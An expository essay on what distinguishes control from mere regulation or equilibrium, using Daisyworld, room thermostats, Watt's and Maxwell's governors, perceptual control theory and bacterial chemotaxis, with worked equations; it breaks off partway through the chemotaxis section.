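Ecologists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether ecosystems regulate themselves. One side, drawing on physiology and cybernetics, thought they did so through negative feedback and treated disorder as abnormal. The other side thought disorder was normal and doubted the comparison with organisms and machines. The philosopher Gregory Cooper has since complained that both sides argued in circles, for instance by treating a population's return to its earlier size as proof of a particular mechanism.

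### Does the biosphere look after itself?

Daisyworld answers the original objection fairly well, because its temperature holds steady without any planning. Dawkins also objected that some daisies would cheat by not making pigment while still benefiting from the good climate. Lovelock therefore added grey daisies that grow slightly faster than the others. They flourished when the temperature was ideal and dwindled when it was not. In Lenton and Lovelock's runs, life survived over exactly the same range of brightness as it did without the grey daisies.

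It is less clear how much of this applies to the Earth. On Daisyworld, whatever warms a black daisy also warms the planet, so what helps the individual tends to help the whole. Wood and colleagues say this match is not particularly common in the real world. Weber (2001) adds in *On homeostasis in Daisyworld* that the regulation depends on relations the modellers specified in advance. The fixed temperatures of the patches, which account for most of the regulation, seem to have no parallel on Earth.

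Dawkins and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that Gaia could not have evolved such feedback, because there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring. Arthur replies that selection can work without a population or reproduction, as long as a system varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. An observer will then tend to find the system in a long-lasting state. Daisyworld's albedo meets all three conditions, and the Earth's might. But Arthur accepts that a consistent account of this kind is not evidence that it happened. A state can also last a long time without being good for its inhabitants, as with the overheated black daisies.

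The geologist James Kirchner separated two claims that people often confuse. Weak Gaia holds that life has some stabilising effect on the Earth, while strong Gaia holds that life is the main thing stabilising its climate. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues have produced some of the best evidence against the strong claim. In their simulation, an Earth without life stayed habitable for 4.5 billion years while the sun brightened by about 30 per cent. The weathering of rock acted as a thermostat, in the loose sense. Warmth speeds up the reactions that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. The simulated planet ended at just under 14 °C, the same temperature as the real Earth before industry.

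Lenton and Lovelock had estimated in 2001 that removing the organisms that now cool the Earth could warm it to between 40 and 75 °C. They added up separate effects of life on weathering and clouds, and warned that other feedbacks might make the true total smaller. The newer model improves on this by calculating the interior, ocean and atmosphere together, but part of its ocean chemistry was tuned to match today's inhabited planet. It shows that a lifeless Earth could plausibly have stayed habitable, but leaves open how much life has affected the climate we have.

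This does not refute weak Gaia, but weak Gaia falls far short of a biosphere that looks after itself. The real biosphere often does the opposite, as when plankton strip the ocean's surface of nutrients. On Daisyworld, the researcher Keeling added a plant that was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33 °C. In a cool period it crowded out the black daisies and kept heating the planet. The white daisies died out early, and eventually all life did. The extinction came from the same competition for ground that had kept the temperature steady. An animal that looks after itself responds to its own hunger, and a biosphere that looked after itself would need some part that responded to the state of the planet.

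## A room thermostat: what the reference signal adds

A room thermostat has the part that Daisyworld lacks, a state that stands for the temperature the room should have. A simpler version of the earlier room model makes it easy to see what this part adds. Let d be the temperature the room would have with no heating. This is the outdoor temperature plus whatever sunshine and people add. Let o be the heating, measured by the number of degrees it adds once the room has settled. The room's temperature p is then

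p = o + d

and the thermostat's law is

o = K(r − p)

where r is the dial setting and K is the gain. The temperature depends on the heating and the heating depends on the temperature, so both equations have to hold at once. Putting the second into the first gives p = Kr − Kp + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Kr + d) / (1 + K)

With the dial at 20 °C and d at 5 °C, a gain of 9 brings the room to 18.5 °C. The error is 1.5 degrees, which produces 13.5 degrees of heating, exactly enough to raise the room from 5 to 18.5 °C. At 19 °C the heater would add only 9 degrees, so the room would cool. A gain of 99 brings the room to 19.85 °C.

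If a frost lowers d to −5 °C, the room settles at 17.5 °C with the lower gain and 19.75 °C with the higher one. The ten-degree drop outside cools the room by one degree with the lower gain and a tenth of a degree with the higher. In general, the loop divides any change in d by 1 + K.

Three other rooms serve as comparisons. The first has no heating. The second has a heater on a timer, which somebody has programmed to add 15 degrees because that is the right amount on a 5 °C day. The third has a thermometer on the outside wall and a heater that adds 20 degrees minus the outdoor temperature. In the last column of the table, guests add 3 degrees of warming.

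| Heating | 5 °C outside | −5 °C outside | 5 °C outside, with guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 °C | −5 °C | 8 °C |
| Timer | 20 °C | 10 °C | 23 °C |
| Outdoor thermometer | 20 °C | 20 °C | 23 °C |
| Thermostat, K = 9 | 18.5 °C | 17.5 °C | 18.8 °C |
| Thermostat, K = 99 | 19.85 °C | 19.75 °C | 19.88 °C |

On an ordinary 5 °C day, the timer does better than either thermostat. Its plan specifies the right amount of heat for that day, but the timer does not respond when the room temperature departs from 20 °C, even if "20 °C" is written on its case.

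The heater with the outdoor thermometer can handle the frost because it responds to the cause of the disturbance rather than to an error. Ashby and his colleague Roger Conant called this cause control and pointed out that it can in principle be perfect. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, replies that perfect control would require compensating exactly for every disturbance, at exactly the right time. Nothing measures the room's temperature, so any error stays uncorrected, as the example of the guests shows. In the terms used here, this heater only modulates the room's temperature.

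The dial setting and d play symmetric roles in the thermostat's formula. The room's temperature is a weighted average of the two, with weights of K and 1, so at K = 1 it would settle at 12.5 °C, halfway between them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* finds a similar symmetry in the general equations of the loop and concludes that control runs in one direction only because K is large.

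On the strict definition, the roles of controller and controlled do not depend on one's point of view. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) concluded that they do, because the temperature of the room makes the thermostat switch and the heating helps to produce that temperature, so the heating partly controls the thermostat. The influence does run both ways, but warm air changes only the sensor's reading and cannot turn the dial. Neither the room nor the heater contains anything that represents the state the thermostat should be in.

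### What makes the dial setting a reference

*Defining control* (Powers and Leach, 1995) reproduces a definition of feedback control from Katsuhiko Ogata's 1970 engineering textbook. Under this definition, which already contains most of the requirement, feedback control tends to reduce the difference between a system's output and its reference input, and it "does so on the basis of this difference." Many things reduce a difference, but to act on the basis of one, a system needs some physical arrangement that makes the difference available to it.

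The reference has to be a physical state, but it need not be a temperature. Oxford University Press' *Thermoregulatory Control, Fever, and Behavioral Fever* points out that a thermostat set to 20 °C contains something that corresponds to that temperature, rather than an object that stays at 20 °C. For example, the dial might set a voltage of 0.1 volts per degree, so that 2 volts stands for 20 °C. The sensor uses the same scale and gives 1.85 volts when the room is at 18.5 °C. The comparator subtracts the sensor's voltage from the dial's, and the remaining 0.15 volts drives the heater.

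The state must also be available to the controller. If the wire from the dial breaks, the pointer still shows 20 °C but no longer affects the heating. The state must also be adjustable separately from the rest of the system, as the dial is.

A plain power knob on an electric heater meets all of these conditions. Its position is a physical state, it acts on the heater, and anyone can change it separately. But the knob sets the heat regardless of the room's temperature. Nothing subtracts that temperature from a target, so the heater cannot respond when the room is too warm or too cold.

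Physiologists who teach homeostasis use a similar test. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) calls a variable homeostatically regulated only if the body has a sensor for it, a mechanism that establishes its normal range, an error detector, a controller and effectors. The paper's labels differ from those in this report. It calls blood pressure a "regulated" variable because the body senses it, and heart rate a "controlled" variable because the body changes it without sensing it directly. In this report's terms, the body controls blood pressure by modulating heart rate.

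These conditions do not yet explain why the dial setting is normative, meaning that it specifies how warm the room should be rather than how warm it is. In a room at 18.5 °C, a thermometer that shows 20 °C is wrong, and its reading should be corrected. A thermostat set to 20 °C in the same room turns on the heater, which changes the room's temperature. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The thermometer's reading is supposed to fit the room, whereas the thermostat makes the room fit the dial.

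A thermostat contains a state of each kind, a sensor reading like a thermometer's and a dial setting. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes the device in terms of desire and belief. It closes its switch because it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that the switch will provide one. These words are not literal, but the comparison is apt, since a desire, like the dial setting, is not mistaken just because the world fails to match it.

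Direction of fit also separates the dial from the tank of warm water that heated a room through a shared wall. The dial's setting stays the same when the room is cold, whereas the tank cools towards the room's temperature as the room warms towards the tank's. Suppose the room starts at 10 °C and the tank at 20 °C, no heat escapes to the outside, and the tank takes nine times as much heat as the room to warm by one degree. Both end at 19 °C, so the room has warmed by nine degrees and the tank has cooled by one. A bigger tank would still cool, though by less.

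"Normative" has a thin meaning here. A thermostat set to 35 °C has a reference just as much as one set to 20 °C, even though few people would want a room that hot. This leaves open whether the norm belongs to the thermostat or, as Winning holds for simple thermostats, to the people who designed or installed it.

### Any equilibrium can be given a target

There is a serious objection to all this. Many systems that settle down obey, at least roughly, the equation

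dx/dt = a − bx

in which something flows in at a constant rate a and is lost at a rate proportional to x. The same equation can be written as

dx/dt = −b(x − a/b)

The rearranged equation looks like a controller's law, with a/b as the reference and b as the gain. On this reading, the room with the constant heater is a device that corrects departures from 17 °C. If rearranging an equation is enough to supply a reference signal, then requiring a controller to have one doesn't rule anything out.

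Researchers on body weight face this problem in practice. Suppose, as a great simplification, that someone eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for each kilogram of body weight. The person's weight settles at 80 kilograms. If the person loses 5 kilograms through illness, they burn 150 kilocalories a day less than before and slowly regain the weight. The model contains no target of 80 kilograms, although the body appears to defend one. Speakman and Hall (2023) describe a model of this type, the dynamic equilibrium model, in which body fat only appears to be regulated around a reference point. Weight is stable because changes in weight inevitably change the energy a body uses.

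According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, Wirtshafter and Davis drew two versions of a feedback loop in 1977, one in which body weight settles without an external reference signal and one with that signal added. They asked whether the available data gave any reason to prefer the second.

We can answer the objection by asking whether the supposed target can be varied on its own and whether anything compares it with a measurement.

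In the room with the constant heater, the supposed target changes with the weather. When the cold front lowered the outside air from 5 to 0 °C, the room cooled from 17 to 12 °C, and the target given by the rewritten equation also fell to 12 °C. On this description, the room is always at its target once it has settled. A room with a thermostat can settle off target, for example at 18.5 °C when the dial is set to 20 °C.

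Rewriting the thermostat's own equation shows the same thing. With time in suitable units, the room's temperature changes at the rate o + d − p. For a gain of 9, with the dial at 20 °C and d at 5 °C, this becomes

dp/dt = −10(p − 18.5)

The algebra gives a target of 18.5 °C, although no part of the thermostat stands for that value. So the rewriting supplies a target where there is none and gets the wrong one where there is a real one. (The two values would coincide in a controller that also accumulated its error over time.)

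However, being able to vary the target independently is not enough to make a device a controller. An engineer could mark the constant heater's power knob in degrees, so that each degree added 100 watts. Turning the knob would change a without changing b, so the supposed target could be varied independently. Only the requirement for a comparison rules this heater out, because nothing compares the knob's setting with a measured temperature.

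The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison, which is hard to define in physical terms. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, concede that the comparator is "often only implicit", because some devices respond directly to the difference between two inputs. In an old-fashioned wall thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as it cools until it touches an electrical contact, and the dial moves the contact. The gap between the strip and the contact is the error. The strip is the sensor and also part of the comparator and the switch.

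That gap probably counts as a comparison, while the temperature difference between the room and the tank does not, because the bend of the strip is a signal. It stands for the room's temperature but supplies none of the heat, and someone can interfere with it separately, for instance by holding a match under the strip. With the tank, the coldness of the air itself draws the heat through the wall. The tank's temperature can also be varied on its own, since someone could warm it to 22 °C without touching anything else, so independent variation doesn't distinguish the two cases. The distinction between a signal and a direct cause is real but seems to be one of degree, and there may be devices in between for which it is unclear whether they make a comparison.

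The reply also requires knowledge that people often lack. Modell and colleagues say that in most cases nobody knows which molecules or cells generate a physiological set point. Some systems clearly behave "as though there is a set point signal," but that wording leaves open whether the signal exists. For those systems, the two questions suggest what to look for but do not settle whether there is a signal.

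### Powers and the control of perception

Powers built a theory of behaviour, called perceptual control theory, on the controller's loop. Its central claim is that a control system keeps its perception of a variable close to the reference. Powers uses "perception" to mean the signal from the sensor, without implying consciousness.

The loop keeps the sensor's reading steady, even when this makes the room colder. Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat warms the sensor by 2 degrees but has no noticeable effect on the room. With a gain of 99 and d at 5 °C, the sensor's reading settles at 19.87 °C, very close to the dial setting, while the room falls from 19.85 to 17.87 °C.

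The psychologist Richard Marken applies the same idea to people. A person drinking tea brings the cup to their lips each time, although it gets lighter with every sip. *The Study of Living Control Systems* takes up William James's contrast between iron filings drawn to a magnet and Romeo making his way to Juliet. A card placed in front of the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo climbs a wall or finds another route. James thought this was the mark of purpose, but purposes seemed to require a future event, the goal, to cause a present action. A reference signal solves this problem because it exists now, inside the system, and affects behaviour as any other present cause would.

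In Powers's theory, another control system usually sets the reference. Suppose the room's occupant wants 20 °C, feels cold at 18.5 °C and turns up the dial. At a gain of 9, the dial has to be at about 21.7 °C for the room to reach 20 °C, or at 22.8 °C in the frost. The occupant's control loop contains the thermostat's loop, and its output, the dial setting, is the thermostat's reference.

Powers and colleagues proposed that the nervous system is a stack of such loops, many levels high. The lowest correspond roughly to the spinal reflexes, which control sensations from the muscles. A second-order loop sets the sensation that a first-order loop then brings about, without producing muscular force itself. Loops that added their forces directly would tend to fight one another, so the only workable way for a higher loop to act on a lower one is to set the lower loop's reference. Powers and colleagues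 idealised the scheme from what they called a "neurological hint". They assumed that the whole stack would be stable, and admitted that they would have given up if asked to design one.

Other psychologists had already applied control theory to people, mainly pilots and gunners, but they put the reference signal outside the person. In their diagrams, a target on a display is the reference, and the person moves the stick in response to the error shown. Powers called this the "man-machine blunder". He accepted that it does no practical harm if the aim is to stop pilots flying into the ground, but he seems to be right that it is a mistake if the aim is to understand the pilot. Two pilots looking at the same display can steer for different headings, so something in each pilot, not the display alone, must set the reference.

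### Finding the controlled variable

If behaviour controls perceptions, an observer has to find out which ones, since many effects of a controller's actions are by-products. In Powers's "test for the controlled variable", the observer guesses which variable is controlled, then disturbs it in a way that should change it if nothing controls it. If the variable changes as expected, the guess is wrong. If it stays nearly constant, the observer checks that the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance and that the system can sense the variable.

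The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, which stays nearly constant in both the window and lamp trials. It does not control the heater's output, which rises when the window opens. Nor does it control the temperature of the room, which hardly changes when the window opens but falls by two degrees with the lamp beside the sensor, without the heater preventing it.

The disturbance in such tests shows clearly in the controller's actions. When the frost lowers d by 10 degrees, the thermostat with a gain of 99 raises its heating by 9.9 degrees, from 14.85 to 24.75. Marken treats this near-perfect opposition to the disturbance as one of the two main characteristics of control. The other is that the perception stays close to the reference.

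Seeing a variable resist disturbance is still not enough to show that something controls it, though this test does rule out many simple equilibria. Joslyn's example is a ball at the bottom of a valley. If the ball is pushed up the side, it rolls back, but if the valley changes shape, it comes to rest somewhere else. A controlled ball would stay at one point on the valley's side while the ground shifted beneath it. A boiling liquid fails the test in the same way, because it boils at a steady rate for a given heat, but the rate changes as soon as the heat does.

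The room next to the tank passes, however, because it obeys the same equation as a room with a thermostat. If the shared wall let through 99 times as much heat per degree as the room loses to the outside, and the tank were big enough to stay at 20 °C, the room would respond to every disturbance just as it would with the better thermostat. In the frost, the heat from the tank would rise by the same 9.9 degrees' worth. Warming the tank to 22 °C would also have the same effect as turning the dial to 22 °C.

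The only way to distinguish the two rooms is to experiment on the parts, for example by misleading the sensor with a lamp or cutting its wire, as in MacKay's 1952 test. Powers's full test can exclude the tank because it includes a check for a sensor, which a test that only applied disturbances would lack.

Regulation also produces consistent results, which weakens Marken's general argument that organisms must be control systems because they produce consistent results in a world full of disturbances. The argument is much stronger for Romeo, who reaches the same end by very different routes, than for a steady body weight, which a passive balance of intake and expenditure could also explain.

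### Joslyn on rules and laws

Joslyn thinks control differs from other kinds of stability because it depends on meaning, or in his terms, requires semantic relations. His example is a simple organism that lives in the sea near a thermocline, a boundary with warm water above and cold water below. The organism has three internal states, "too hot", "too cold" and "just right", and can go up, go down or do nothing.

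There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules that assign one action to each state. Only three keep the organism near the boundary. Under all three, the organism goes down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold. The rules differ only in what it does when the temperature is just right, and doing nothing is best then because it avoids needless movement. Narrowing the 27 rules to these three takes log₂(27/3) ≈ 3.17 bits of information, which natural selection supplies in an organism.

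No physical law makes an organism go down when it is too hot. It could go up instead, though it would soon come to harm. Joslyn therefore distinguishes laws, which could not be otherwise, from rules, which hold only because something selected them. Such a rule resembles a code, in which one thing stands for another by arrangement. In this limited sense, he says, "too hot" means "go down" to the organism, and he stresses that such meaning needs no intelligence or consciousness. Joslyn (2001), in *The semiotics of control and modeling relations in complex systems*, holds that semantic relations require selection, whether by evolution or by human design.

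His distinction also separates the thermostat from the tank, because the link between cold and heating is a rule in the thermostat but a law in the tank. An electrician can swap two wires so that the thermostat heats the room when it is already too warm, but no similar change to the tank would make heat flow from it into a room warmer than the tank.

The line between the thermostat and the tank is not perfectly sharp. Somebody also chose to put the tank next to the room and fill it with warm water, and once the thermostat is wired, it follows the laws of physics as strictly as the tank does. But people could choose how the thermostat responds, whereas they could choose only the conditions under which the tank does. Joslyn concludes more boldly from this that control exists only in living things and in what they make. He does not prove it, and supports it mainly by observing that nobody seems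 to have found an exception on Earth.

Requiring semantic relations is also different from requiring a reference signal. Joslyn's organism follows a rule, but it has no separate state representing the right temperature to compare with its present one. That value is built into the sensor, which responds with "just right" at one temperature and "too hot" at another. Evolution could change the value by changing the sensor, but the organism has nothing that corresponds to a dial. The organism controls its temperature on Joslyn's account, but it is at best a borderline case on the strict definition, because the sensor would have to count as holding the reference and making the comparison as well as sensing the temperature.

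## Watt's steam governor: is there a reference signal in it?

A steam engine that drives a row of looms slows down when a weaver connects another loom and speeds up when one stops. James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps these changes small. Like a thermostat, it has a sensor and acts on a separate supply of energy, but it has nothing that looks like a dial.

*The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) traces the idea for Watt's governor to windmills. Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, so British millwrights built devices that pressed them back together. In 1787 one of them, Thomas Mead, used a whirling pendulum to sense the speed. Watt's partner Matthew Boulton saw a similar device at a London mill in May 1788 and described it to Watt, who had a governor running on an engine by about the end of the year. Watt and Boulton did not patent it, and they asked their first customers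 to hide it from view.

The engine turns a vertical spindle. Two arms hang from hinges at the top, each with a heavy ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. As they rise, they slide a sleeve along the spindle. A lever connects the sleeve to the throttle valve in the steam pipe. When the engine speeds up, the valve closes a little and the engine gets less steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

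A short calculation gives the angle of the arms. Suppose a ball of mass m hangs on an arm of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, while the spindle turns at ω radians per second. Keeping the ball on its circular path takes a horizontal force of mω²l sin θ, and holding it up takes a vertical force of mg, where g is the strength of gravity. The arm supplies both forces, so their ratio must be tan θ. This simplifies to

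cos θ = g / (lω²)

Arms half a metre long hang straight down when the spindle turns at less than about 42 revolutions a minute. They stand at 45 degrees from vertical at about 50 revolutions a minute, and at 60 degrees at about 60 revolutions a minute.

### The lasting offset

Suppose the valve is fully open when the arms' angle θ is 45 degrees and shut when it reaches 60, and that its opening varies linearly with cos θ in between. Suppose also that the engine's turning force is proportional to the opening, and that the spindle turns once for each turn of the engine. The speed is steady only when the turning force equals the load, so half the full load needs a half-open valve.

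| Load (share of full load) | Valve opening | Arm angle | Revolutions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45° | 50.3 |
| 3/4 | 75% | 49° | 52.3 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 53° | 54.4 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 57° | 56.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 60° | 59.8 |

The engine runs slower under a heavier load for as long as the load lasts. Engineers call this drop in speed an offset. The linkage causes it, because the arms have to hang lower to hold the valve further open, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. To restore the old speed, the operator has to "touch up" the governor setting, as Farm Collector puts it. The instrument trade calls this manual reset.

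Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, therefore objects to the usual description of the governor as a device for keeping speed constant. The governor keeps the steam matched to the load as the load varies, and it needs changes of speed to do so, as the table shows. But Weinberger points out that a bathtub with an open drain also matches its outflow to its inflow. The weavers value the governor because the speed changes so little while it adjusts the steam.

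### Where is the desired speed?

Textbooks often write the governor's law with a "desired" speed in it. If s is the valve's opening as a share of fully open, and the owner wants the speed that goes with half load, the law for this governor is

s = 0.5 + 4.83(cos θ − 0.604)

Here 0.604 is the value of cos θ at 54.4 revolutions a minute. The same law can also take the form

s = 1 + 4.83(cos θ − 0.707)

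in which the desired speed seems to be 50.3. The two equations describe the same governor and give the same opening at every angle. Weinberger makes a similar point about a standard textbook treatment, where the "desired" angle turns out to be a placeholder that shifts with the load. Weinberger concludes that nothing inside the governor corresponds to its desired speed.

The offset and the rewriting alone would not justify this conclusion, because a simple thermostat also stabilizes short of its reference and its law can be rewritten in the same way. But we can tell from the thermostat's dial which version of the law describes the mechanism, and Watt's plain governor has no part that could tell us this.

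The speeds in the table depend on the length of the arms and how the linkage joins the sleeve to the valve. In a real governor they also depend on the masses, because the balls have to lift the sleeve. If the links that lift it are as long as the arms, a sleeve of mass M multiplies every speed by √(1 + M/m), where m is the mass of each ball. With 2-kilogram balls, a 0.4-kilogram sleeve raises the half-load speed from 54.4 to 59.6 revolutions a minute. The designer presumably chose these quantities with a speed in mind, but that intention affected the engine only once, like the intention of the person who set the reservoir's valve and then left.

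We can call a reference implicit when the mechanism's parameters jointly fix its value, and explicit when a separate state represents that value. The strict definition of control requires an explicit reference, so Watt's plain governor regulates the engine's speed without controlling it. Under Joslyn's definition, the governor does control the speed, because the link between speed and steam is a rule rather than a law. A millwright could have linked the arms the wrong way round, so that the valve opened as they rose.

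Diagrams can hide the difference. Mayr draws the float regulator of an ancient Greek water clock with an arrow labelled "desired position of float". In the clock itself, a rising float throttles the inflow, and the level it holds depends on the shape and position of the parts. But explicit settings are older than Watt's governor. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes a furnace regulator by the Dutch engineer Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633, with screws for altering what we would now call the set point. In 1783 the Parisian inventor Bonnemain built a water heater with a dial for the desired temperature.

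### A spring and a screw

Many later governors used springs, which made them smaller and faster. Suppose a spring pulls each 1-kilogram ball towards the spindle. At 300 revolutions a minute, a ball 10 centimetres from the axis needs an inward force of about 99 newtons to stay on its circle. If the spring pulls with 99 newtons at that distance, the ball stays there and holds the valve at a certain opening. If someone then tightens the spring with a screw until it pulls with 109 newtons at the same distance, the ball stays there only at 315 revolutions a minute. An engine that needs that valve opening therefore runs 5 per cent faster, although the load, the balls and the valve are unchanged.

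Like the thermostat's dial, the screw's setting is a physical state that anyone can change separately. The governor compares it with a measurement, because the sleeve moves when the balls' outward pull differs from the spring's inward pull. The balls' pull is a signal in the same sense as the thermostat's metal strip, since it depends on the engine's speed but supplies none of the steam. If the belt driving the spindle slips off, the balls fall inwards and the valve opens wide, however fast the engine is going. By these tests, the spring-loaded governor controls the speed.

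The screw that adjusts the spring probably matters less than it appears to in making the governor a controller rather than a regulator. A thermostat with its dial glued at 20 °C still compares the room's temperature with a reference. By the same reasoning, a spring that nobody can adjust would still provide a reference, as long as its tightness sets the speed.

Gravity does not provide the reference signal in Watt's governor, although it pulls the balls inwards, as the spring does, and affects the engine's speed. On the Moon, the same engine would run at about 20 revolutions a minute under full load instead of 50. But the weight of the balls does not represent any speed. Making the balls heavier increases their weight and the force needed to keep them on their circle in the same proportion, so without a heavy sleeve the speed would not change. The strength of gravity is also not a state of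 the governor.

This answer works less well for a governor with a removable collar on its sleeve. Swapping a light collar for a heavy one raises the speed, much as tightening the screw does. A governor that regulates and one that controls may therefore differ only by a few hundred grams of iron in the collar, which might count against the strict definition. Still, the collar makes a practical difference because it lets an operator or a second mechanism choose the engine's speed without rebuilding the governor, just as a thermostat's dial lets the occupant of a room choose its temperature.

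### Maxwell's moderators and governors

Engineers already had their own distinction, which divides regulators differently from this one. In his 1868 paper *On Governors*, the physicist Maxwell divided speed regulators into moderators, which leave an offset, and governors, which remove it. He credited the names to the engineer Siemens.

A moderator acts on the machine with a force F(v − V), where v is the actual speed, V is what Maxwell calls the normal speed and F is a constant that sets the strength of the response. If P is the driving power and R the resistance, both expressed as forces, the speed settles at

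v = V + (P − R) / F

For example, if V is 100 revolutions a minute, F is 10 units of force per revolution a minute and P exceeds R by 20 units, the machine runs at 102 revolutions a minute for as long as the excess lasts. Watt's governor is a moderator under this scheme.

In what Maxwell calls a true governor, the same force moves a separate piece instead. This piece keeps tightening a brake or closing a valve while the machine runs too fast, and does the reverse while the machine runs too slowly. It can come to rest only when the speed is exactly V. In modern terms, its position accumulates the error over time. Maxwell analysed several controllers that could hold a quantity constant more than fifty years before the 1920s, the decade to which Weinberger dates them.

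Removing the offset makes a machine more likely to become unstable. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin built a governor that kept a coil spinning steadily in the experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, as Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* recounts. When its users adjusted it to correct the speed more and more quickly, it eventually broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked. He showed that such a governor is stable only if

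(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

where M and B are the inertias of the machine and the separate piece, Y is the drag on the piece and G is how strongly its movement brakes the machine. A stronger brake needs more drag, which is why Jenkin's governor had a weight hanging in a thick liquid.

Maxwell's distinction concerns how exactly a device holds a value, while the distinction between regulation and control depends on whether some part of the device represents that value. Some devices hold a value exactly and others only approximately, and both kinds exist with and without such a part.

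| | Implicit reference | Explicit reference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves an offset | Watt's plain governor | Thermostat with a gain of 9 |
| Removes the offset | Thomson's governor | Jenkin's governor |

Jenkin's governor is in the right-hand column because of its weight. A spinning piece rubs against a loose wheel and tends to turn it so that it applies the brake, while the weight W pulls the wheel the other way. The machine settles at

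V = V₁ + W / F

where V₁ is the lowest speed at which the governor acts. If V₁ is 90 revolutions a minute and F is 10, a weight of 100 units holds the machine at 100, and a weight of 150 units holds it at 105. Maxwell introduces the weight for another reason, to take the brake off again, but it does the work of a reference. It does that work imperfectly, since the held speed also depends on friction between surfaces whose condition changes.

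The physicist William Thomson's governor removes the offset purely by balancing forces. In a simplified version, a spring of stiffness k pulls each ball inwards with a force kr, where r is the ball's distance from the axis. A ball of mass m turning at angular speed ω needs an inward force of mω²r to stay on its circle. Both forces are proportional to r, so they balance at every distance if ω = √(k/m), and at no distance otherwise. With a ball of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 987 newtons per metre, that speed is 300 revolutions a minute. At 301, the balls keep moving outwards, tightening a brake, until the machine slows to 300. CodeCogs' *engine governors* calls this type isochronous and warns that, without friction, it always moves to one extreme position or the other. Thomson's brake prevented this by keeping the swings small.

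Weinberger thinks a governor with no offset has to keep track of its set point internally, because it must accumulate deviations from it. Thomson's governor does accumulate deviations, in the position of the balls. It also returns to 300 revolutions a minute whatever the load, so it holds a definite speed, unlike Watt's. But it gets the deviation from an imbalance between two forces, and at the held speed the spring's pull can have any value within its range. Pre-tightening the spring with a screw would bring the offset back rather than shift the held speed. One could still say that the spring's stiffness stands for that speed, but by that standard the daisies' growth optimum would also be a reference. While both kinds of daisy are alive, the temperature halfway between the black and white patches returns to exactly that optimum, though the planet's average temperature usually differs from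 it.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Philosophers of mind know Watt's governor from Timothy van Gelder's 1995 paper "What might cognition be, if not computation?", which used it to suggest how a mind could work without representations. Van Gelder contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the necessary change in steam pressure and valve position, adjust the valve and start again. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, without any such sequence of steps.

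Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms still represents the engine's speed. Both philosophers take a representation to be a stand-in for something else, which lets a system behave appropriately towards that thing. Bechtel stresses that something must use the stand-in. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added arms whose angle varies with the speed and can move the valve.

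Van Gelder noted that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they describe one without using the word when they explain that the arms rise with the speed and so close the valve. Van Gelder also argued that the arms' angle does not correlate properly with the speed, because it lags behind whenever the speed changes. But a representation can be wrong or out of date. If the engine jumps from 50 to 60 revolutions a minute, the arms are still near 45 degrees for a moment, and the valve stays as wide open as it should be at 50. The same would happen if the arms jammed. This favours Bechtel, because the valve follows the speed the arms indicate even when the engine is running at a different speed.

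Van Gelder's main argument was that engine speed and arm angle determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too subtle to count as representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state could not stand in for something it also affects. He seems to be right, since a thermostat's sensor reading helps change the temperature it measures. Bechtel grants that this is very low-level representation, far from concepts or sentences, so his reply largely doesn't answer van Gelder's broader doubts about minds.

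Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about whether the governor represents the engine's actual speed. Whether it represents the desired speed is a separate question, although van Gelder's computational governor would need to represent both. In Watt's plain governor, arms at 53 degrees indicate that the engine is turning at about 54 revolutions a minute, but not whether that is too fast. Bechtel's test for representation, applied to the desired speed, requires a state that stands in for that speed and a part that uses the state. The plain governor has no such state, because its valve responds only to the arms. In the spring-loaded governor, the sleeve responds to both the pull of the balls, which stands for the actual speed, and the setting of the screw, which stands for the desired speed.

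## Bacteria and engineered cells: set points made of chemistry

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has no screw or dial to set a target, but it returns one feature of its swimming to nearly the same value after large changes in its surroundings. It swims in runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that turn it in a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of a nutrient at two places at once, so it compares concentrations over time. When an attractant (a substance it swims towards) becomes more concentrated, the cell tumbles less often, so its current run lasts longer. Over many runs, this carries it towards the attractant, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

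If the concentration rises and stays at its new level, the tumbling rate drops, then returns to its earlier value within minutes. Biologists call this adaptation, or exact or perfect adaptation when the return is complete. Without adaptation, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly tumble and could not respond to any further rise. According to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the resting rate stays the same over a 100,000-fold range of attractant concentrations.

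### The methylation loop

The cell's attractant receptors form complexes with an enzyme, CheA. When a complex is active, CheA attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which binds to the motors and makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the complexes less active, so the cell quickly starts to tumble less.

A slower process acts on the same receptors. The enzyme CheR makes them more active by attaching methyl groups, and the enzyme CheB removes those groups. CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which speeds CheB up. When attractant arrives and activity falls, CheB therefore removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them, so the receptors become more active again.

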